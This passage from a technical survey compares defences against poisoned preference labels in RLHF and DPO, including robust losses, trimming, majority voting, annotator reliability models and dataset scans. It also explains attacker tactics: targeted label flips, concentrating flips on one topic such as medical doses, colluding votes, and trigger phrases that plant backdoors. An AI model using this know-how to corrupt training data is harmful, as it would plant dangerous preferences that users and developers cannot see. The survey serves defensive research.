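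The choice of loss seems to matter little when labels are flipped for privacy but not corrupted. Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,442 safety comparisons labelled this way at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, using three losses that all allow for the flip rate. The resulting policies won 61.5% to 62.0% of comparisons against the model before preference training, and win rates varied more between runs than between losses.

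### Collecting new labels during training

Coverage can improve if labellers compare responses that the policy writes during training. Weng and colleagues proved limits for this online setting with a method called SquareXPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another, a labeller compares them, and the policy trains on all the labels so far. An extra term in the loss makes the policy more likely to write responses that the reference policy rarely writes.

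After $T$ rounds, the corruption terms are still $\alpha$ if corruption comes before any privacy flips and $c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha$ if it comes after. The sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. But the coverage factor now depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all the policies. With responses A, B and C, sampling each a third of the time ensures that no policy chooses a response more than three times as often as it appears in the data, so the coefficient is 3, compared with 1,000 for the fixed dataset.

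In the example with two flipped labels, the policy would start writing C, new labellers would see it, and most of them would prefer A, so the two flips would soon be a small minority. But the attacker can also label the new responses, so the term $\alpha$ never disappears. The proof still holds if the attacker bases the bad labels on earlier rounds, as long as the corrupted rounds are picked at random.

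The benefit may be much smaller for real chatbots, because a model can write an enormous number of long answers and the best coverage coefficient could also be enormous. The online limits apply to reward minus the KL penalty, while the offline limits apply to reward alone, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Dropping the pairs that fit worst

Mandal and colleagues designed a form of RLHF to withstand a stronger attacker, who can rewrite responses as well as labels in a share $\alpha$ of the pairs. Their method fits a reward model, sets aside the share $\alpha$ of pairs that fit it worst, refits it on the rest and repeats until the fit stops improving. When the data covers every feature direction, the method uses a robust reinforcement-learning algorithm to find a policy for that reward. Under weaker coverage, it also builds a set of plausible rewards and chooses a pessimistic policy.

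Three proven limits on the performance loss rest on different assumptions about the data's coverage. If the data covers every direction well, the limit is almost proportional to $\alpha$, the share of corrupted labels. If it covers only the directions in which the comparison policy differs from the data, the limit grows as $\alpha^{1/4}$, which is about 0.47 when 5% of labels are corrupted, ignoring constants. Under a different condition on the comparison policy's average features, the limit grows as $\sqrt\alpha$, or about 0.22 at the same 5%.

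The "almost proportional" dependence is exactly $\alpha\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}$, and the factor multiplying $\alpha$ is sizeable at realistic rates. At 5% corruption the expression equals 0.28, so the strongest coverage assumption gives a larger number than the third one. The first limit also requires $\xi$ to be at least five times $\alpha$. In the politeness and accuracy example, where $\xi$ is 0.01, this would allow at most two corrupted pairs in 1,000.

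The second limit requires an impractical amount of data. The number of pairs needed grows as $d^5/\alpha^3$. With only ten features and 5% corruption, that is 800 million pairs, ignoring constants. Using the method also requires knowing $\alpha$, and Mandal and colleagues have tested it only in preliminary simulations of a simple grid world.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona's simpler algorithm gets $\sqrt\alpha$ where this method gets $\alpha^{1/4}$, but their attacker can change only labels. They also found an error in the proof of the first limit, which had left out the factor $1/\gamma$. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper has a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features.

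### Estimating the noise in each label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, assume that corruption adds an amount $e_i$ to the reward gap of pair $i$ before the labeller chooses. Honest labels have $e_i = 0$. Changing a gap of 3 to −3, for example, takes an $e_i$ of −6. Their training objective estimates these amounts, penalises large ones, and adds pessimism and a length penalty. They prove that the RLHF and DPO versions of this objective have the same optimal policies.

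Their limit on the loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i |e_i| + \text{complexity}}{N}},$$

where the complexity term measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. This shrinks as fast as it would with clean data only if the total corruption grows no faster than $\log N$. For the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness dataset, $\log N$ is 10.7, which is less than two flips of size 6. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels at that size, the corruption part is about 0.55 however large the dataset grows. For a fixed size of flip, it grows as $\sqrt\alpha$.

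The theorem gives no evidence that estimating the noise helps. It requires the penalty on the noise, $\lambda$, to be at least $\sigma(R)$, where $R$ is again the largest reward. The estimated noise is non-zero only when the model assigns the observed label a probability below $1-\lambda$. With rewards between 0 and $R$, no label has a probability that low, so every estimate is zero and the same limit holds with the noise correction switched off.

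Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.7$ for the full method. This setting applies the correction to labels with a probability below 30% under the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public dataset without adding any corrupted labels, then compared its answers with GPT-4's, adjusting for length.

| Method | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Full DPO version | 7.61% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% |
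| Noise correction only | 7.04% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.29% |
| Pessimism only | 5.50% |
| No preference training | 4.92% |

The noise correction was slightly better than ordinary DPO here, and pessimism alone was worse. The experiment did not include an attack, so neither result shows how well the methods would work if someone corrupted the labels deliberately.

### Why the limits do not rank the methods

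Comparing upper limits on lost performance does not show which method loses less, because a high limit may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak method. SquareχPO's limit improved from $\sqrt\alpha$ to $\alpha$ without any change to the algorithm, so a ranking by upper limits would have moved it up even though its performance was the same.

The limits also omit different constants, but these don't affect the factor by which a given corruption term shrinks when the corrupted share falls from 5% to 1%.

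| Result | What the attacker controls | Growth with $\alpha$ | Reduction from 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, all features covered | chosen labels | $\alpha$ | 5 times |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, weaker coverage | chosen labels | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 2.2 times |
| Weng and colleagues, SquareχPO | labels on randomly selected pairs | $\alpha$ | 5 times |
| Mandal and colleagues, all features covered | chosen labels and responses | $\alpha\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}$ | 3.3 times |
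| Mandal and colleagues, comparison policy covered | chosen labels and responses | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | 1.5 times |
| Chen and colleagues | noise in each label | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 2.2 times |

Proving that one method is worse requires a lower bound on its loss that exceeds the other method's upper bound, for the same data and attacker. The coverage result of Song and colleagues comes closest, since it shows that plain DPO can fail under partial coverage, but it assumes clean labels. For chosen labels under weaker coverage, the best known lower bound grows only as $\alpha$, so the $\sqrt\alpha$ in the table may be too pessimistic.

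The proofs also apply to a different form of RLHF from the one most teams use. The version with the better coverage term uses a confidence set around its reward model and has no KL penalty. None of these proofs covers PPO with a single reward model and early stopping, which is the form of RLHF used in the main poisoning experiments.

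## Choosing a training loss that limits the damage

A robust loss changes how strongly training responds to each label. Most robust losses take little more compute than the ordinary loss, so they are an obvious first defence. But each one relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong, and it can do worse than plain DPO when that assumption is false.

As before, let $z$ be the reward gap (for DPO, the implicit reward gap) in favour of the response marked as preferred, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary loss. Both methods share this loss, so a robust loss written in terms of $z$ can be used for either, although in RLHF it protects only the reward-model stage.

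### Correcting for a known rate of random flips

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z).$$

At a flip rate of 10%, the observed label has a weight of 0.9 and the opposite label a weight of 0.1. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased and propose rDPO, which subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

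$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a 10% flip rate, the weights are now $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ and $-0.1/0.8 = -0.125$. Averaging the loss over the chance of a flip gives $\ell(z)$ a coefficient of $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ and $\ell(-z)$ a coefficient of $-0.9 \times 0.125 + 0.1 \times 1.125 = 0$. So on average, rDPO has the same loss on flipped data as DPO has on clean data.

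Suppose 100 honest labels split 80 to 20 between responses A and B, and randomly flipping 10% of them changes the split to 74 to 26. DPO fits a 74% preference for A. Conservative DPO fits 69%, which is further from the original 80%, while rDPO recovers the 80%.

Most pairs have only one label, however, and the two losses behave differently on them. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$ for conservative DPO and $\sigma(-z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, conservative DPO stops widening the gap once it reaches 2.2, which limits overconfidence in a single label. rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125, so it keeps widening the gap for as long as training lasts and can make that overconfidence worse.

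Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections under DPO and RLHF. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and scored the reviews from 0 to 1 with the sentiment classifier that had supplied the original labels.

| Labels and loss | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
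| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, rDPO's correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

rDPO's correction helped both methods, whereas the conservative loss helped only RLHF. The task is an easy one, since even plain DPO scored 0.88 with 40% of its labels flipped. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the reported improvement in Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model was 51% for rDPO, 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

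Both losses require the flip rate as an input. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Cross-validation is harder for a team that suspects poisoning, because its validation labels may contain the same flips.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate treats every pair alike. Newer methods use the model being trained to estimate whether each label was flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped and the model scores the rejected response 3 points above the chosen one, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance that the label was flipped, because honest labellers would choose the lower-scored response in such a pair only about 5% of the time.

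RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, alternates between estimating these probabilities and training with them. It divides each pair's weight between its label and the opposite label. Flipping-aware DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead uses logistic regression to predict each pair's flip probability from measurable features. This suits mistakes with a known pattern, such as labellers choosing badly when both answers are long. The method's guarantee no longer holds if the chosen features don't predict the flips.

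*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, that the two responses are too close for the label to mean much. It begins with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's gap with the recent average. It mixes three losses according to the result: one that follows the label, one that reverses it, and one that discourages a strong preference either way.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so that the probability of the observed label is

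$$w\,\sigma(z) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-z).$$

Their method, RW-DPO, is ordinary DPO when $w = 1$. At $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and at $w = 0$ its label is reversed. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model ranks the pair against its label by a clear margin. In their language-model runs, the settings kept $w$ above about 0.54, so RW-DPO could remove almost all of a label's effect but never reverse it. When the model ranks a pair against its label by a gap of 3, lowering $w$ to this floor cuts the gradient weight from 0.95 to less than 0.01.

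Luo and colleagues compared five losses on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 preference pairs, two epochs of LoRA training and three random seeds. They gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each policy's answers to those of a policy trained with DPO on clean labels.

| Loss | No flips | 10% random | 20% random | 30% random |
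|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO performed no worse as the flip rate rose. They also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of their advantage must come from something other than correcting the injected flips. They may be correcting mistakes that were already in the data, or preventing DPO from fitting every label too closely.

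RW-DPO also found only some of the flips, lowering the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO spread the weight on reversed labels almost randomly across flipped and correct pairs. Cho and colleagues report better separation in their own tests with 20% of labels flipped, where a flipped pair had a higher estimated chance of being flipped than a correct pair about 73% of the time. The two groups measured different quantities, so both could be right, but neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO is reliable enough to produce a list of bad labels.

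Both methods need a reasonably well-trained policy to assess labels. After one epoch, their win rates were only about 39%, though the other losses were lower still, at 29% to 30%. This need for training conflicts with stopping early as a precaution against backdoor attacks, because Pathmanathan and colleagues found that extra epochs made small attacks much stronger.

RE-PO did less well in tests by Cho and colleagues. Its win rate against DPO trained on clean labels fell from 47% with 5% of labels flipped at random to 39% with 30% flipped, while PLC-DPO's fell from 67% to 62%. The test had only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap of more than 20 points between the two methods at the 30% flip rate is hard to attribute to chance. A method called rDPO scored 27% at that rate, but Cho and colleagues credit it to a different paper from Chowdhury's, so it may not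 be the same method.

### Why success on random flips says little about chosen ones

If an attacker flips 40 of the 50 labels about medical doses in the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, the overall flip rate is 4%, far below what PLC-DPO and RW-DPO tolerated in the experiments. But 80% of the medical labels now favour the dangerous dose, so a model trained on them learns to prefer it. A method that weakens or reverses labels that conflict with the model's preferences will then do so to the ten correct medical labels. Setting rDPO's flip rate to the true overall rate of 4% doesn't help either, because it raises the fitted preference for the dangerous dose from 80% to 83%.

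Random flips rarely form such a majority, so the rest of the data is a sound basis for identifying wrong labels.

The same failure can occur even when flipped labels are not a majority on any single comparison. Luo and colleagues describe an attack in which the flips make all the labels consistent with a slightly different rule. DPO learns that rule, and RW-DPO starts from the DPO solution and stays close to it. When they simulated flips tied to an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO's estimate of the true preference direction was off by 14 degrees at a 10% flip rate, and DPO's was off by 16. At 40%, both were off by about 58 degrees.

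rDPO has an additional weakness. A label flip shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by $\beta v$, and rDPO divides this shift by $1-2\varepsilon$. Each flip is therefore 1.25 times as powerful when the assumed rate is 10%, and 2.5 times as powerful when it is 30%. Random flips push in many directions, so the magnified shifts largely cancel out. An attacker can choose flips that all push the same way.

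Yang and colleagues show how much this matters in their paper on defences. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest potential effect, and to push the policy towards a target opposite to the one that clean data would produce. The numbers below are KL divergences from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, so zero would mean that the attack had no effect.

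| Loss | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Flips towards a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

rDPO was the best of all the losses tested against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, even though it was told the exact flip rate each time. Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, did almost as badly. An attack on 30% of the labels is extreme, but the reversal is large enough to rule out choosing a loss on the strength of random flips alone. Fu and colleagues likewise found that rDPO did little to stop backdoors planted with flipped labels.

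### Limiting the pull of labels the model rejects

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its idea from methods for handling outliers in regression. It gives each pair its own correction $\delta_i \ge 0$, which can explain away a label that doesn't fit, and charges a price $\lambda$ for using it:

$$-\log\sigma(z_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,\delta_i.$$

The best value of $\delta_i$ is zero if the gap $z_i$ is already above $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, and the pair then trains as usual. Otherwise $\delta_i$ makes up the difference, which keeps the pair's gradient weight at $\lambda$ however strongly the model favours the other response. R3M is therefore equivalent to capping each pair's gradient weight at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a pair with a flipped label and $z_i = -3$ has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.95. But uncorrupted labels on evenly matched pairs also lose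 weight, from 0.5 to 0.3.

The corrections apply during reward model fitting, and PPO then optimises the fitted reward without further correction. R3M also works with DPO because its derivation uses only the gap $z_i$. In DPO, the cap limits how much one isolated label can change the policy.

A cap protects against an unusual minority of labels, but it backfires when most labels are wrong. Suppose 60 labels favour the wrong response, B, and 40 favour the right one, A. The ordinary loss fits a 60% preference for B. A cap of 0.3 treats the 40 correct labels as outliers, which raises the fitted preference for B to 80%.

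R3M's theory also requires the share of corrupted labels to shrink as the dataset grows, which won't happen if an attacker supplies a fixed share of the labels. In simulations by Luo and colleagues where only clear-cut comparisons had been flipped, a closely related method applied its correction to 99% of the flipped labels but also to 35% of the honest ones. RW-DPO lowered the weight of 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the honest ones.

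Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne introduced in 2025, goes further than a cap. Its loss makes a label's pull shrink towards zero as the model's disagreement with it grows, and labels with very little pull can then be listed as likely mistakes. The squared loss in SquareχPO behaves in a similar way. The simplest loss of this kind multiplies the ordinary gradient weight by the probability that the model gives to the label:

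| Gap in favour of the label | Ordinary weight | Capped at 0.3 | Shrinking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.007 |

A single absurd label can do almost no harm under such a loss. But if the model has already learned the flipped labels, the correct labels get almost no weight and the model cannot recover. The poor results for Dr. DPO are a reason for caution, because with the setting that Yang and colleagues used, its weights are the shrinking ones in the table, up to a common scaling factor. Hölder-DPO uses a different loss and may do better, but it would need to pass a test with deliberately chosen flips before a team relied on it.

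### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

Trim-K gives each pair an impact score, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, which measures how much flipping its label would shift the gradient. It removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to judge the labels. A flip doesn't change the score, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence which pairs are removed.

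Soft-Trim-K keeps those $K$ pairs but gives them less weight, with the smallest weights on the pairs with the highest scores. With $K = 50$ and one of the paper's settings, the weights rise from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to 0.95 for the fiftieth. Both methods require an upper limit on the number of flips. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, and setting it too high wastes unflipped pairs.

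In the same experiment, with $K$ set to the true number of flips, Yang and colleagues tested both methods with and without a penalty on the distance between the policy's weights and those of the reference policy.

| Loss | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Flips towards a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
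| DPO with weight penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with weight penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with weight penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did extremely well against the highest-impact flips, but this attack corrupted exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The targeted attack is a more informative test. Trim-K removed only 42% of the pairs flipped in that attack, and on its own it did worse than plain DPO because it also discarded honest pairs that counteracted the flipped ones.

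Combining Trim-K with the weight penalty greatly reduced the damage, but most of the reduction came from the penalty. Without any trimming, the penalty cut the damage from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only a little further, to 0.118. The penalty has a drawback, since on clean labels it moved the policy 0.069 away from ordinary DPO. WDPO, a loss designed for shifts between populations rather than for attacks, scored 0.103 against the targeted flips, better than any version of Trim-K. But it also scored 0.096 on clean labels, so much of its apparent robustness probably comes from learning less from the data.

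At lower corruption rates, these defences can do more damage than the attack. A second experiment used 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. When the targeted attack flipped 5% of the labels, the divergence was 0.010 to 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.024 to 0.039 for Trim-K with the weight penalty. When the attack flipped 20%, Trim-K with the penalty was better than plain DPO on all three datasets.

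Yang and colleagues also tried choosing $K$ by comparing each trained policy with one trained on clean labels. Although a fifth of the labels had been flipped, the $K$ they chose this way removed nothing in 16 of 18 cases for the unpenalised versions of Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. In practice, a team would have no clean policy to compare with, so choosing $K$ would be even harder.

### What Trim-K's guarantee is worth

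Trim-K comes with a proof that holds for every possible set of up to $K$ flips. The proof limits how far the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data can be from the gradient on the full, clean data. Without any defence, $K$ flips can shift DPO's average gradient by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among $N$ pairs. The closed-form limit for Trim-K, with $s_{(K+1)}$ for the highest score among the pairs it keeps, is

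$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}\right)}_{\text{honest data removed}} + \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{remaining flips}}.$$

The first sum equals DPO's worst case, and the other terms can only add to it, so the closed-form guarantee for Trim-K is never better than the one for plain DPO. The same is true for Soft-Trim-K.

Take 1,000 pairs and at most 50 flips, or 5% of the labels.

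| Impact scores | Worst case for plain DPO | Closed-form limit for Trim-K | Part due to remaining flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs score 1 | 0.050 | 0.153 | 0.053 |
| 50 pairs score 2, the rest 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 50 pairs score 2, the rest 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.005 |

Trimming limits the attacker in the second and third rows, where the remaining flips can shift the gradient by only 0.026 or 0.005 instead of 0.100. But the proof must also allow for the harm done by removing 50 honest pairs, and its estimate of that harm is as large as the attack that trimming prevents.

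The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every removed pair contributes a gradient of the maximum size in the same direction. Real pairs' gradients often point in different directions, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute almost nothing. In the second row, trimming gives a better guarantee than plain DPO if removing the honest pairs shifts the gradient by less than about 0.074. The team can't calculate the true shift because it doesn't have the clean labels.

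The case for trimming therefore depends on two conditions that the theorem doesn't establish. First, a small group of pairs must have far higher scores than the rest. Otherwise trimming leaves the attacker as strong as before, as in the first row. Second, the removed pairs must be mostly redundant, so that the remaining data teaches the same preferences. A team can check the first condition from the scores alone. The second is doubtful in safety data, where a pair with a helpful answer and a dangerous one may have a high score because the two responses differ so much.

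For a neural network, the scores change during training, so the proof no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tried a small nonlinear policy with eight hidden units and again flipped 30% of the labels. The weight penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. They have not tested trimming on a full language model.

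### What each loss needs and what it costs on clean data

The figures in the table come from different experiments and are not on a common scale. "Error" is the relative error in the fitted reward weights in Luo and colleagues' simulations, where ordinary DPO had an error of 0.162 on clean labels. Win rates are against DPO trained on the same clean labels.

| Loss | Stage it applies to | What the team must supply | Cost on clean labels |
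|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | reward model or DPO | flip rate | error of 0.239 |
| rDPO | reward model or DPO | flip rate | none if set to zero; error of 0.445 when it had to assume some flips |
| RE-PO | DPO and related losses | starting estimate of label reliability | average win rate of 44% to 53%, depending on the model |
| Flipping-aware DPO | DPO | features that predict mistakes | small if the features predict flips well |
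| PLC-DPO | DPO | strength and timing of corrections | none seen; average win rate of 54% to 63% |
| RW-DPO | DPO | how much disagreement to tolerate | none seen in the language model; error of 0.178 |
| R3M | reward model or DPO | price of a correction | error of 0.466 for a closely related method |
| Hölder-DPO | DPO | how fast a rejected label loses weight | learns less from difficult honest pairs |
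| Trim-K | DPO | upper limit on flips | divergence of 0.018 with $K$ at 30% of the pairs |
| Soft-Trim-K | DPO | upper limit on flips | divergence of 0.007 with $K$ at 30% of the pairs |

Several of the DPO losses could also be used to train a reward model. For example, Trim-K's scores need only the factor $\beta$ removed if the reward is linear. But the effect on the final policy would still depend on PPO, and Chowdhury and colleagues measured that effect only for random label flips. No one appears to have measured how much a robust reward-model loss protects a PPO policy against flips chosen by an attacker.

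## Checking the labels and the trained model for manipulation

Robust losses work best when a team knows roughly how many labels are wrong and which ones they are. Checking the labels can provide some of this information and can help the team reject a bad dataset before training on it. The checks are the same for RLHF and DPO until training starts.

### Records, caps and separate roles

The easiest protection is to record, for every pair, who wrote the prompt, which model wrote the responses and who chose the label. If a labeller later turns out to be dishonest, the team can remove everything that person contributed instead of hunting for bad labels one at a time. Fu and colleagues point out that model owners usually lack this full history, because they rely on outside annotators or other companies' models.

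A cap on each annotator's share limits what one person can do, but it does little against someone who runs several accounts. In a dataset of 42,537 pairs, a 0.5% cap is 212 pairs. A team of 40 with equal workloads would label about 1,060 pairs each, so the cap would require at least 200 annotators. The cap should also apply within each topic. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 50 about medical doses, a labeller with a 2.5% share has 25 labels. If labellers can choose their pairs, that person could use all 25 on medical doses and force a tie on that topic. Random assignment would give them about one medical pair.

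Having one person write the prompt and another label the responses protects mainly against backdoors. Suppose 5% of the prompt writers and 5% of the labellers work for the attacker, and the company pairs them at random. Triggers appear in 5% of prompts, but an accomplice labels only one in 20 of those. Training on the other 19 labels teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Separating the two jobs doesn't stop an attacker who only flips labels. When users rate answers to their own prompts, the company would need someone else to label those answers again.

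Anthropic did not take all of these precautions with its early public dataset. Rando and Tramèr note that it did not try separate roles, because a single annotator per prompt gave good results. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic also did not filter the annotators by how often they agreed, though it banned a few whose data was very poor.

### Several labels for each pair

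If 5% of annotators are malicious, act independently and always mark the worse response, and honest annotators never make mistakes, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. With five labels the figure is 0.1%. But honest annotators do disagree, and this changes the result. The table also shows what happens if they choose the worse response one time in six, which is roughly what the agreement rate in InstructGPT implies.

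| Annotators | One label wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ones never err, 5% malicious | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Honest ones err one time in six, none malicious | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Honest ones err one time in six, 5% malicious | 20.8% | 11.2% |

In the last two rows, the attackers add 4.2 percentage points of wrong labels when each pair has one label, and 3.8 when each pair has three. Voting removes many honest mistakes but hardly reduces the errors the attackers add, because an attacker often needs only one honest mistake to win the vote. Repeated labelling therefore protects best on clear-cut pairs, where honest labellers rarely err. The informed attack on DPO targets confidently ranked pairs, which are probably the same ones.

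Annotators must also be unable to choose which pairs they label. If 1,000 pairs get three labels each, attackers who control 5% of the labels have 150. By placing two on each of 75 pairs, they can win the majority vote on all 75 and corrupt 7.5% of the dataset. With only one label per pair, the same share of labels would corrupt at most 5%.

To reduce the cost of getting a majority from three labels, the team can collect two and ask for a third only when those two disagree. The majority is the same, and at InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, this takes about 2.3 labels per pair instead of three.

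### Random re-checks

Re-checking a random sample of pairs takes less work. If 0.5% of pairs are poisoned, the chance that a sample of $n$ pairs includes at least one poisoned pair is $1 - 0.995^n$, which reaches 95% at about 600 pairs.

Even if the sample includes a flipped pair, annotators may not recognise it. Those 600 pairs would contain about three flips, but honest annotators would disagree with the original label on about 164 of the 600 anyway. The total number of disagreements doesn't help much either, because the flips raise the disagreement rate by only 0.23 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 240,000 re-checks, several times the size of the dataset.

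Re-checking is more useful on pairs with an obvious answer. If honest people disagree on only 2% of these pairs and flipped labels are as common there as elsewhere, re-checking 600 pairs would reveal about 12 honest disagreements and three flipped labels, few enough for an expert to read them all.

Teams can also hide pairs with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary pairs. An annotator who flips every label fails these immediately, but one who flips labels on a single topic passes unless some of the questions cover that topic. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%, and that monitoring is hard because annotators differ and most pairs have no established correct answer.

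### Estimating who is reliable

A team that collects several labels per pair can estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing the correct answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, model each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true preference. Their method estimates the true preferences from the labels, uses those estimates to calculate the matrices, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

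Accounting for each annotator's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose one annotator who is right five times in six prefers A, and two who are each right one time in six prefer B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand and the annotators err independently, the probability that A is better is 125/126, or about 99%. Labels from an annotator who always flips them are also informative once the team knows this, because it can reverse them.

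An attacker who is usually honest is much harder to find. An annotator with a typical accuracy of 83% who flips 5% of their labels still scores 80%, which looks like an ordinary difference between people. If most annotators on a topic are colluding, the method may treat the honest ones as unreliable.

Huang and colleagues also lower a pair's weight in the DPO loss when reliable annotators disagree about it. But the weight never falls below half its maximum, so a corrupted pair that survives the first step still has considerable influence on training.

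Removing inconsistent annotators also has drawbacks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that doing so reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the people removed may hold a minority view that the model ought to learn from.

### Scanning the dataset before training

Outside reward models can check every label without extra human work, but background disagreement is again a problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. In a dataset of 42,537 pairs, a rate of 25% would flag about 10,600. Even if those included all 212 pairs poisoned in a 0.5% attack, only about one flagged pair in 50 would be poisoned.

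Removing pairs with suspect labels can still improve the model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent method used six public reward models and removed every pair in which most of them gave the higher score to the response labelled as worse. After DPO on Llama 3 8B, this method raised the average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets, for example from 6.3 to 8.5 on a safety dataset. Flipping the suspect labels instead lowered the score on that dataset to 3.2. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts or two bad responses, which changing the label cannot fix, and some had been labelled correctly.

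These datasets contained no planted attack, so the improvement may come mostly from removing poor data. Public reward models may also have been trained on the public pairs the team wants to check, and if so, they could share the corruption.

Checking labels in groups can reveal attacks that can't be detected by checking each pair separately. Suppose an outside reward model agrees with 73% of honest labels, and 212 poisoned prompts share an unusual phrase. The model would disagree with about 57 of those labels if they were honest and about 155 if they were all flipped. Chance variation is only about six, so the phrase would stand out among a very large number of others. If an attacker flips 26 of the 50 medical labels, disagreements rise from about 13 to 25, an increase of roughly four times the chance variation. That would stand out among a few hundred topics but perhaps not among many thousands.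 These calculations assume that the reward model's own mistakes aren't concentrated on the same phrase or topic.

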